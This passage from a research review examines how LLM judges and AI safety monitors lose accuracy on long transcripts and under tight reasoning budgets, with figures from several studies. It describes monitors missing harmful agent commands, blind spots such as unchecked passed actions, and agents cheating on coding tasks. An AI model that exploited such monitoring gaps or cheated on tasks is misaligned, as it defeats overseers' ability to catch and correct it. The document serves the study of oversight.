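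The prompt's wording probably explains another part of the result, the small gap for wrong recipients and ruled-out categories even in short runs. The standard prompt included an instruction that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious, and following it could lead a monitor to give those violations low scores.

Yang and colleagues had more success when they split the work between two calls. The first call reads the whole run and extracts a list of relevant facts, which they call a ledger, and the second scores the run from the ledger alone. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, this kept the gap above 1.5 for most types of violation. However, the second model did not always treat a neutral list of three ordinary payments as suspicious, and the weakest monitor, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations.

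It is unclear how much of the improvement came from shortening the text. The first call's instructions described what to extract for each type of violation, while the standard monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behavior. Specific instructions alone can make a large difference. In a separate test of monitors in *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), adding one sentence about what to check raised average balanced accuracy on short sessions from 58.9% to 83.8%.

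### An average that describes no monitor

Xu also tested how length affects monitors that are given all the information they need. The monitor had to decide whether a service had leaked one customer's data to another. It received two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed between them, and a rule to block the reply if the value it gave differed between the runs. The monitor therefore only had to find two values and compare them. Xu varied session length from 2 to 64 turns.

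Only two of the seven models became less accurate as sessions grew longer, although the average over all seven declined smoothly. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Two losses of 39 points lower a seven-model average by only 11 points, which looks like a slight decline in every model. Both failing monitors had been almost perfect on short sessions, so a team that tested them only on those would have missed the problem.

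The models in this test are fairly old (they include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), and their verdicts were limited to 40 tokens, which left no room to reason in writing. A current monitor that reasons first might do better on long records, so a team has to test its own monitor on records of several lengths.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A grader may also have to say where a run went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models transcripts of failed runs and asked for the critical error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. An answer counted only if it named the exact step.

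| Where the failed runs came from | Average number of steps | Accuracy, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | 9 | 29–47% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 29 | 20–35% |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 29 | 42–53% |
| Who&When, crafted by hand | 52 | 12–28% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 52 | 14–32% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 60 | 9–19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 120 | 7–17% |

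Accuracy generally falls as runs get longer, but poor reading is only one possible reason. A random guess is right about once in 9 tries on the shortest runs and once in 120 on the longest. Longer runs also contain more errors to choose from. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 errors, of which only 50 were critical, and the agents had later repaired 62% of the rest. Human annotators also found long runs harder. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.91 for tau2-bench and 0.67 for SWE-Bench Pro. The software also cut transcripts that were too long for the direct prompt, so truncation caused some of the loss. The task matters a lot too, since GAIA and tau2-bench have runs of the same length but very different results.

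*AgentProcessBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the same graders did two tasks on the same runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower at judging individual steps and 11 to 22 points lower at locating the first error. Gemini stayed fairly stable with thinking turned on but got much worse without it, much as Opus 4.6 did in the padded transcripts.

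Qi and colleagues built a system, also called TrajDebug, that goes through a run step by step. At each step, the grader receives the step's full text, summaries of the previous two steps, and a very brief record of everything earlier. The system discards a suspected error unless the grader can quote both the mistake and the instruction or fact it contradicts. Average accuracy rose from 25.7% to 34.1% with the same underlying model.

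The system depended on its summaries. The full system averaged 38.6% on tau2-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but only 17.6% when the researchers replaced the summaries with plain truncation. That was worse than the 30.1% the model reached with a single direct prompt. In the previous section, a judge did worse when a summary replaced the source. Here the summaries covered only the distant history, and the grader still had the exact words of the step it was checking.

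### Long translations and reports

Model-based graders can lose accuracy on documents far shorter than any context limit. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, asked three models to mark the errors in machine translations. They presented the same translations as short segments of one or a few sentences, as whole documents, and as groups of five documents. Source and translation together averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, respectively. Because the text was identical, the models should have marked the same total number of errors at each length.

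The models marked far fewer errors in the longer texts. The score adds up penalties for marked errors, so the same translation scored better when the models received more of it at once. With Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, the ranking of translation systems also agreed less with the human experts' ranking.

One possible cause is that a judge processes the document properly but stops listing errors too early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of marked errors when it received a whole document, and about 1,000 in total when it received the same document in segments. Domhan and Zhu suspect that models rarely encounter tasks that call for such long replies, and they note that 99% of ordinary chat replies are shorter than 516 tokens. Stopping early in this way is not output truncation, because the model ends the reply itself and the stop reason is normal.

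To fix this, they give the judge the full source and translation in every call but ask about only one sentence at a time. The number of errors the judge marked then varied much less with document length, and in long documents those errors overlapped more with the ones people had marked. A document of 40 sentences needs 40 calls, although services can cache the repeated text to reduce the cost. The method can also miss a sentence that the translator left out entirely, because no call covers it.

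Further training on 43,307 examples of mixed lengths also made GPT-4o's results steadier. Domhan and Zhu prefer this method where possible because it avoids the blind spot. Adding example gradings of similar length to the prompt barely helped. All three models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar decline for models that look for errors in financial documents. The models' F1, a score that combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, was 58% to 60% on short research reports and 10% to 17% on the longest document types, company bylaws and prospectuses. But these types differ in more than length. The models scored 50% on regulatory documents, perhaps because they had encountered similar rules in training. The translation study is better evidence about length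 because the sentences stayed the same.

On other tasks, length has no consistent effect. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human experts on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. The best of 32 model and prompt combinations agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. The mean was 56.4%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two texts.

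They then sorted the texts in each of their six datasets by length and split them into four equal groups. For four of the stronger judges, accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning, and research reports that kept their original formatting. On a second set of research reports, the judges did best on the second-shortest group. Some judges did better with longer texts on creative writing, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern. What the judge had to check against sometimes made a bigger difference than length. On the chains of reasoning, a reference answer raised average accuracy from 55% to 82%.

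One case shows how a long answer can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general background, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max, the judge, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### Missed defects and false alarms

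Most of these errors were lenient. Monitors missed harmful commands, translation judges left errors unmarked, and Qwen3-Max overrated a long answer. Only the monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* became too suspicious.

The design of each test helps explain the difference. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms rare, so their monitors could err mainly through misses. A translation judge that stops listing errors early can only mark too few. Yang and colleagues used a five-point scale and set no target for false alarms, so suspicion could rise with the amount of unexplained activity. A team therefore can't assume that its grader will become more lenient on long inputs, and it needs to measure both misses and false alarms.

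*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that measuring only how often a judge flags faulty runs can be misleading. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those runs, and it flagged the clean originals just as often because its input was identical.

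The right measure of what the judge could detect is its flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean originals, which here is zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. For long transcripts, the same subtraction at each length would show whether a monitor has lost the ability to detect harm or has only become more or less likely to flag transcripts in general.

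### Whether the verdict shows the loss

A single verdict usually doesn't show that the grader read a long record poorly. The word "false" on the first line looks the same whether the record was 20,000 tokens long or 900,000. The translation judge does list fewer errors when it reads poorly, but a good translation also produces a short list. The problem is visible only across many items, for instance when the number of marked errors per thousand words keeps falling as documents get longer.

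A second call to the grader can sometimes expose a poorly grounded verdict. Chen and colleagues showed judges each pair of texts twice, in opposite orders. On creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs by choosing the text in the same position both times, and Kimi-K2.6 did so on 10.6%. This check finds only some of the bad verdicts, because a judge can choose the wrong text both times.

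Refusals and rejected requests are easier to see. On the split-payment runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to give a score in every run of up to 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. An operator can count these cases if they are recorded separately. Chen and colleagues counted refusals and inputs that were too long as wrong answers, so their accuracy figures combine poor judgment with missing verdicts.

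*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows how such a combined figure can hide different problems. In it, small models built for quick decisions had to choose the better of two responses to inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Two of them, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, accept only 32,000 tokens and rejected most of the longer items. Their accuracy was about 46% with rejections counted as errors, but 73.8% and 70.4% on the items they answered. A third, Clef-flash, rejected 72 of the 243 items and was right on only 43.9% of the rest, which is close to chance. The three headline figures are within about two points of each other, but the first two models needed shorter inputs, while the third was unreliable even on the inputs it accepted.

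## How accuracy changes with the grader's reasoning budget

Teams limit a grader's reasoning tokens to save time and money. A grader with too few tokens can give a poor verdict even when it has all the evidence it needs. Whether a limit makes verdicts worse depends on what the grader has to work out and how the team imposes the limit.

### Four ways to impose a budget

| Method | What the caller sets | What happens if the task needs more |
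|---|---|---|
| Low effort | A level, such as "low" | The model reasons briefly, then gives a verdict that may be worse |
| Thinking off | A switch | The model gives its verdict straight away |
| Hard output limit | A maximum number of tokens | The reply stops, possibly before any verdict |
| Forced closing | A maximum number of thinking tokens | Software ends the reasoning and has the model answer from what it has so far |

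Results from effort settings, hard output limits and forced closing shouldn't be pooled, because the same token count can reflect either finished or interrupted reasoning. A grader that used 500 thinking tokens may have finished a short line of reasoning on a low effort setting, or the software may have stopped it on its way to 3,000. If a hard output limit stops it, the grader may return no verdict, and the team can count those cases. Forced closing always produces a verdict, even halfway through a calculation, and that verdict looks the same as one based on finished reasoning.

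A larger budget may also go unused, as it did with Opus 4.6 in Martin and Roger's tests.

### Ten tokens or 8,192

In the SLMJury study, Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge saw a question and its correct answer, then decided whether another model's response was correct. Thirteen of the judges were tested under two limits, 10 tokens and 8,192 tokens, with 64,824 judgments at each limit. The table gives overall accuracy for eight of them.

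| Judge | Parameters | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

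All four judges with fewer than 2 billion parameters did better with the larger limit, while all four with 8 billion or more did worse, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Results were mixed for judges of sizes in between.

The effect of a larger token limit varied widely by task, which overall accuracy doesn't show. When the limit rose from 10 to 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-4B gained 23 points on WinoGrande, where the question is which noun a pronoun refers to, but lost 6 points on GSM-Plus, a set of math word problems. Eight of the 13 judges did worse on math with the larger limit, and the five that improved all had 3 billion parameters or fewer. On general reasoning, eight judges did better with the larger limit.

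The judge had the correct answer, so grading a math response mostly meant comparing two results, and ten tokens are enough to do that. A longer analysis gave the judge more chances to make mistakes. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96.0% to 85.5%, with errors concentrated on responses that had partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. It tended to follow the response's argument when it only needed to check the result.

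Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the difference in instructions. The prompt for the 10-token budget told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the prompt for the 8,192-token budget asked for step-by-step reasoning. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the prompt. It also tested no budgets in between, so it can't show where accuracy starts to change.

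The remaining three judges, all reasoning versions of Phi-4, always generate reasoning before giving a verdict. They could not reach a verdict within 10 tokens, so Laddha and colleagues ran them only with a limit of 8,192 tokens, where they scored 83.3% to 88.8%. A team that replaced Phi-4 with one of these models but kept the 10-token limit would go from nearly 90% accuracy to no verdicts.

### What happens between the extremes

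*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) has the most detailed curve. Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a list of options without writing any text, and Li and Wagle tested whether an ordinary language model could do the same job. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, with no further training, 231 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from JevBench, a benchmark for models like Jev.

In the version called "Thinking Jev", the model could reason before answering, up to a fixed number of tokens. If it hadn't finished by then, the software closed its thinking block. The software then added the words "Best answer: [" and checked which option number the model gave the highest probability of coming next, so every question got an answer at every budget.

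| Thinking budget | Accuracy | Accuracy on hard questions | Thoughts finished, out of 231 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 64.9% | – |
| 32 tokens | 81.0% | 63.1% | 0 |
| 128 tokens | 82.7% | 65.8% | 0 |
| 256 tokens | 80.5% | 60.4% | 9 |
| 512 tokens | 84.8% | 68.5% | 104 |
| 1,024 tokens | 89.2% | 78.4% | 133 |
| 2,048 tokens | 91.8% | 83.8% | 162 |
| 4,096 tokens | 94.8% | 90.1% | 172 |

Up to 256 tokens, thinking made no significant difference to accuracy. The gain at 512 could also be chance, but from 1,024 onward the improvement is clear. The early tokens helped so little because the model used them to restate the task. With a budget of 128 tokens, 206 of the 231 thoughts began this way, although the limit was in the prompt. Asking the model to end its thinking with a best answer didn't help much either.

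Those unproductive tokens raised the median time per question from 0.2 to 8 seconds at a budget of 256 tokens on Li and Wagle's unoptimized setup.

These results come from one small model, run once at each budget, and JevBench tests general decisions, not grading. A judge grading a long transcript might need far more than 512 tokens before reasoning improves its accuracy. The lack of improvement at small budgets is probably more general than the exact budget at which accuracy starts to rise.

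### Where extra reasoning pays

Two other studies compared Qwen3 judges with thinking switched on and off. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, usually without a correct answer to compare them with. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, and also tried giving the non-thinking judge a rubric, a written list of what to look for. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

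| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning (math and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Thinking helped most where the judge had to check a solution or notice a subtle difference. On safety, the rubric helped more than thinking did. A rubric can state what counts as a proper refusal under a particular policy, which a judge can't work out by thinking harder. The rubric also helped more at 1.7 billion parameters, where the judge scored 84.5% on safety with the rubric and 71.7% with thinking. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety with either.

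Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found on each of three benchmarks that reasoning improved the judge's accuracy most in math and coding. In safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures they examined, the judge's reasoning had introduced irrelevant considerations.

The gains in math seem to contradict SLMJury, where most judges got worse at math when they reasoned. This is probably because SLMJury's judges were given the correct answer, while Jayarao and colleagues' judges had to check the math themselves. Another test by the same team supports this. When they gave the 4-billion-parameter judge a reference answer from a stronger model, its accuracy in the reasoning category rose from 77.1% to 85.7% without any thinking, which is nearly half the gain from thinking.

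The two studies also give different impressions of how much extra compute reasoning takes. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking multiplied total computation by 1.3 to 4.3, but that total includes reading the prompt, which judges must do with or without thinking. In three of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, a reasoning judge used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens. Much of the extra token use adds to waiting time.

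Reasoning made judges harder to sway in some cases and easier in others. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept the same preference in 91% of cases when the two responses swapped places, up from 83%. In SLMJury, however, an instruction to be strict cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points with a budget of 8,192 tokens, but by only 1.4 points with a budget of 10 tokens. With the larger budget, the model apparently reasoned its way from correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

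### Spending the budget on selected items

Zhang and colleagues built a router, RACER, that decides for each item whether the judge should reason. The router is a small neural network that looks at the question and both responses before any grading starts. They train it to solve this problem:

```
maximize    worst-case average of r
subject to  worst-case average of c ≤ C
```

Here r is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not, c is the compute used by the chosen mode, and C is the compute budget. A verdict without reasoning uses 1 unit. "Worst case" covers every mixture of items that differs from the training data by no more than a set amount, since real questions may not resemble the training set. In practice, training gives extra weight to items the judge gets wrong and, in the budget constraint, to items that take a lot of compute to grade.

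On items like those in its training data, the router was at least as accurate as a judge that always reasons and used about half the computation. With C set to 4, its average accuracy across three unfamiliar benchmarks was 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% with judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively, only 0.6 to 1.1 points above the best competing router. When new items needed more computation than the training items, the version that protects against unfamiliar data by limiting worst-case computation stayed within budget but was less accurate than the versions without that limit.

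The budget here is an average, so the router can let the grader finish its reasoning on a difficult item and skip reasoning on an easy one. In "Thinking Jev", an average of 256 tokens per question is enough for the grader to reason on about one question in seven, at the average length seen under the 4,096-token cap. Using the tokens this way would be much better than giving every question 256 if the router could pick the right questions.

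Claude Code's monitor similarly reasons only about actions that its one-token check flags. It never reviews the actions that this check lets through, so it can't correct any that were passed by mistake.

### Facts missing from clinical notes

AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, more than half of their errors were omissions, where the note left out something established in the consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge that reads both the transcript and the note can catch these omissions.

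The researchers couldn't use existing clinician-written notes as an answer key because all 98 they checked, from two public collections, differed materially from the corresponding transcripts. So they repaired the notes and made flawed copies with one error each. In the main test, the flawed copy lacked a fact in 293 pairs and contained something added or altered in 202.

Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the clean one. A tie counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Eight versions of the judge, all without reasoning, had accuracies between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A missing allergy is harder to catch than an invented symptom because the note has no sentence about it for the judge to check against the transcript.

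In practice, a judge has only one note, with no clean copy to compare it to. The best version with a tolerable false alarm rate flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two versions flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues then tested several prompts with a reasoning budget, keeping the wording the same. They raised the reasoning effort from none to high and the output limit from 1,024 to 12,000 tokens. The table shows the scores on 131 omission pairs set aside for this test.

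| Prompt | No reasoning | High effort | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to check accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 | 0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| The same, with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | 0.699 | 0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Careful hand-written prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
| Prompt found by an automated search | 0.546 | 0.669 | 0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

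With more reasoning, the plain prompt gained 0.101 and the careful one 0.013, so the gain measured with one prompt can't be assumed to apply to another. Three of the other setups ended with higher scores than the careful prompt, so a ceiling alone doesn't explain its small gain. Perhaps its examples made the judge follow a procedure that extra thinking couldn't improve. But its high-effort score comes from a single run, and the interval is wide enough to include a moderate gain.

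A small reasoning budget can mislead a team that is choosing between prompts, as the prompt from the automated search shows. The search repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that scored best. The winning version told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. But the search ran every candidate without reasoning, so the judge had no room to follow that instruction, and the prompt looked mediocre. Without reasoning, it caught 10.3% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 9.6%. With reasoning, it caught 32.1%, with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. On the full test set, also with reasoning, it caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

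Those results depend on flagging every note that scores below 10 out of 10, which works only if clean notes nearly always get a 10. Among notes from real scribe products with no confirmed error, only 55.8% got a 10, so a team would have to choose a new threshold for its own notes.

Splitting up the task helped more than reasoning did. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that extracts the facts from the transcript and then gives a separate "present" or "absent" verdict on each. It scored 0.786 with no reasoning in its checking step, higher than any single-prompt judge at high effort. A longer version also graded how serious each fact was. When it flagged only notes missing a critical fact, it caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and it could identify what was missing. A physician co-author reviewed ten notes on which this version and the best ordinary judge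 disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which system, and agreed with the pipeline every time.

Neither more reasoning nor the pipeline solved the problem. When a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, the single prompts stayed near 0.5 at any reasoning budget. A larger budget also helped with added and altered content, so the gap between those errors and omissions didn't close.

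The experiment raised effort and the output limit together, so it can't separate their effects. A Gemini judge caught about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate below 4%, but its service doesn't let users switch reasoning off, so the improvement could come from the model or from the reasoning.

### The monitor's budget and the agent's

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on two budgets, its own and the agent's. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, studied both at OpenAI. Their monitors had to detect, for example, whether an agent had cheated on a coding task that had no honest solution. The score multiplies two rates:

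```
score = share of real cases caught × share of other cases cleared
```

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest runs scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

Giving a weak monitor more computation often improved its detection of a stronger agent's behavior. The improvement was steeper when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) as well as its actions. This makes sense, since a monitor can only use extra computation to analyze the evidence it has. The result suggests that a monitor that doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, such as the one in Claude Code, may gain less from a larger budget.

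The agent's reasoning budget mattered too, because agents that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. A team that lowers its agent's effort to save money may therefore make the agent harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues suggest using a smaller agent at higher effort instead. It can match a larger agent at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it takes more computation overall.

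### When a small budget is worse than none

The reasoning budget affects accuracy most clearly when a model that always reasons before answering has a hard output limit. With a limit of 10 tokens, the Phi-4 reasoning models gave no verdicts, while ordinary Phi-4 was right nearly 90% of the time.

It is less clear whether forcing a judge to stop thinking early makes it less accurate than not thinking at all. In "Thinking Jev", a budget of 256 tokens scored 0.9 points below no thinking, a difference of two questions that could easily be chance. Stronger evidence comes from outside grading, where Skywork-R1V3, a model that answers questions about images, scored lower with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens than with no thinking. A model that is cut off may have abandoned a good first answer without yet reaching a better one. Nobody has shown this for a judge, but a team that forces its judge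 to stop thinking early should also test it with thinking off.

Li and Wagle's figures also suggest why accuracy rises gradually once the flat part ends. At 4,096 tokens, the model finished 172 of its thoughts and got only one of those questions wrong. The software cut off the other 59, and 11 of those answers were wrong. Accuracy at any budget B is a mixture of the two groups:

```
accuracy(B) = f × accuracy when finished + (1 − f) × accuracy when cut off
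```

Here f is the share of thoughts that finish within the budget of B tokens. A larger budget raises f, and average accuracy rises with it. The cut-off group also contains harder questions, so truncation explains only part of its lower accuracy. Finished thoughts had a median length of about 390 tokens on easy questions and 1,744 on hard ones.

As the reasoning budget shrinks, accuracy may decline smoothly over a whole test set even though the change for a single item is abrupt, depending on whether the grader finished reasoning about it. A tighter budget cuts off reasoning on the hard items first. If the grader is then forced to stop and give a verdict, its verdicts on those items look the same as the rest.

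A low effort setting may be safer than a cutoff, because the model can plan shorter reasoning and finish it. In the clinical-notes study, medium effort already raised the plain prompt's score from 0.570 to 0.641, although that was a single run.

A team can estimate a reasoning budget by letting its grader reason without a limit on a sample of items and recording how many tokens it uses on each. At 50 tokens a second, 1,744 tokens of reasoning take about 35 seconds, which exceeds the 30-second deadline in the first section's example. If the grader can't finish reasoning in time on most items, the team will probably get better results by turning reasoning off or using it only on the items that need it most.

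## Whether a grader that was cut short knows it

A verdict forced by a cutoff looks like any other, but a team could have the grader rate its confidence and send low-confidence verdicts to a person or a stronger model. This works only if the grader gives lower ratings when its reasoning has been cut too short.

Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions, not from graders. Grading is similar in that a grader also chooses from a few options, but results on exam questions may not carry over to a grader reading a long transcript. The one direct test of graders' stated confidence gave them complete evidence and let them finish reasoning.

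### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A grader is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence are correct. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, write the usual measures as functions of the reasoning budget B. In plain text, they come to:

```
accuracy(B)   = share of answers at budget B that are correct
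confidence(B) = mean confidence stated at budget B
gap(B)        = confidence(B) − accuracy(B)
ECE(B)        = sum over bands of
                (share of answers in band) × |accuracy in band − confidence in band|
```

The third line is the overconfidence gap, which is positive when the model's stated confidence is too high. The last is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy after the answers are grouped into bands, usually ten, by stated confidence. ECE ignores the sign of each mismatch, so an overconfident band can't cancel out an underconfident one.

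Suppose a grader gives ten verdicts, each at 90% confidence, and six are right. Its accuracy is 0.6 and its mean confidence is 0.9, so the gap is +0.3. All ten verdicts fall in one band, so the ECE is also 0.3. The ECE is never smaller than the gap, but it can be larger. Suppose the grader gives ten more verdicts at 50% confidence, and eight are right. Over all twenty, accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.7, so the gap is zero, but the ECE is still 0.3 because each band is off by 0.3.

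Good calibration doesn't by itself identify the wrong verdicts. If the grader had given each of the first ten verdicts 60% confidence, both the gap and the ECE would be zero, but nothing would distinguish the four wrong verdicts from the six right ones. Confidence can serve as an alarm only if it is lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones. AUROC, the score used earlier for probes, can measure how well confidence separates the two.

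### Cutting the reasoning and forcing an answer

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of interrupted reasoning. They collected 15,377 full runs from seven reasoning models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and general knowledge. They then replayed the runs with cuts at set points between 500 and 64,000 tokens. If a run had finished before the cut, they kept its answer. Otherwise, they gave the model back its unfinished reasoning and made it answer at once.

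Five of the models received a prompt saying that their reasoning had been cut off and asking for exactly two lines, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. For the other two, GPT-OSS 120B and GLM-5.3 Flash, the software closed the thinking block and wrote "Answer:" for the model to complete. Those two got no notice of the cut and reported no confidence score.

Wang and colleagues also gave the end of the unfinished reasoning, about 1,000 tokens, to Jev, the option-picking model from the previous section.

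| Reasoning cut at | Accuracy, model forced to answer | Accuracy, Jev answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 53.4% | 68.0% |
| 500 tokens | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 70.1% | 75.2% |
| 1,500 tokens | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 tokens | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 tokens | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Full run | 76.9% | – |

These averages greatly understate the damage because they include the runs that had finished in time. The cut at 1,500 tokens interrupted 42% of runs, and the forced answers to those questions were right only 56.4% of the time. Any average confidence above 56 on those questions would therefore have been overconfident. But Wang and colleagues don't report the confidence their five models gave at any cut, so the study doesn't show whether a model becomes less sure when it is told about a cut.

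It doesn't show whether the notice improved the answers either. On interrupted questions, Jev beat the five models that received the notice by 6.9 points and the two that didn't by 12.8. The notice may explain the difference, but so may the different models in each group or the different ways the software forced their answers.

Jev's probabilities gave some indication of when it was safe to stop. In another test, Jev read the reasoning so far every 500 tokens. One rule ended the run if Jev's top option was the same as at the previous check and had a high enough probability. Another rule used Jev's answers to two further questions: whether the reasoning had clearly committed to an answer, and whether more thinking was still likely to change it. Wang and colleagues chose the rules and token limits separately for each model and benchmark. The chosen policies cost 71.3% less than full runs and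 lowered accuracy by 0.58 points on average.

The signal was less reliable on hard questions. The same procedure had selected policies that lost no more than one point on the training questions, but it lost 2.59 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of that loss, 1.24 points came from stopping before the token limit because Jev's signals indicated that the reasoning had gone far enough. Since a tight budget cuts off hard items first, a confidence signal may be least reliable on the items most likely to be cut short.

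### Whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident

A grader that was cut short might be less confident than one that finished, if confidence builds up during reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath propose that a model settles on an answer early and each further sentence supports that answer, so its confidence grows while its chance of being right stays the same. Their derivation assumes that the model never revises its first answer, though they acknowledge that real models sometimes do.

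Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also report that overconfidence grows with the reasoning budget. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, report the opposite. The three studies used different tasks and two different meanings of confidence, so their findings are less contradictory than their titles suggest.

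| Study | Task | What "confidence" means | How the budget was set | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiremath and Hiremath | 47 trick questions | The model's confidence in its own answer, as a number | Prompts asking for more or less working | Gap fell from +0.49 to +0.25 |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Guessing how certain experts are about a statement | The level of certainty the model attributes to the experts | A limit on thinking tokens | Guesses rose further above the experts' own ratings |
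| Yoon and colleagues | Factual questions | The model's confidence in its own answer, in ten bands | Cuts at each tenth of the full reasoning | Calibration improved |

Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a frog on a 10-meter wall climbs 3 meters each day and slips back 2 each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but many people answer 10. The mean confidence in this table is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

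| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | +0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | +0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | +0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | +0.245 | 0.015 |

The claim that calibration drifts is based on the last column, which rises and then falls. But each value in that column is smaller than the gap beside it, so the values can't be correct if they describe the same answers as the gap. The gap halved between no reasoning and the most thorough reasoning, although it widened by about 9 points between the brief and step-by-step prompts. Also, only 42% of responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and an unsure model may be more likely to reply in a form the software can't read.

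Mean confidence stayed between 95% and 99% while accuracy varied by 28 points, so the gap between them depended almost entirely on accuracy. A grader that behaved this way would become less accurate when cut short but still report about 95% confidence.

Lacombe and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate science panel and asked it to guess the confidence label the panel's scientists had given each one (low, medium, high or very high). Its guesses averaged 6% above the scientists' ratings with no thinking and 21.3% above with 384 thinking tokens.

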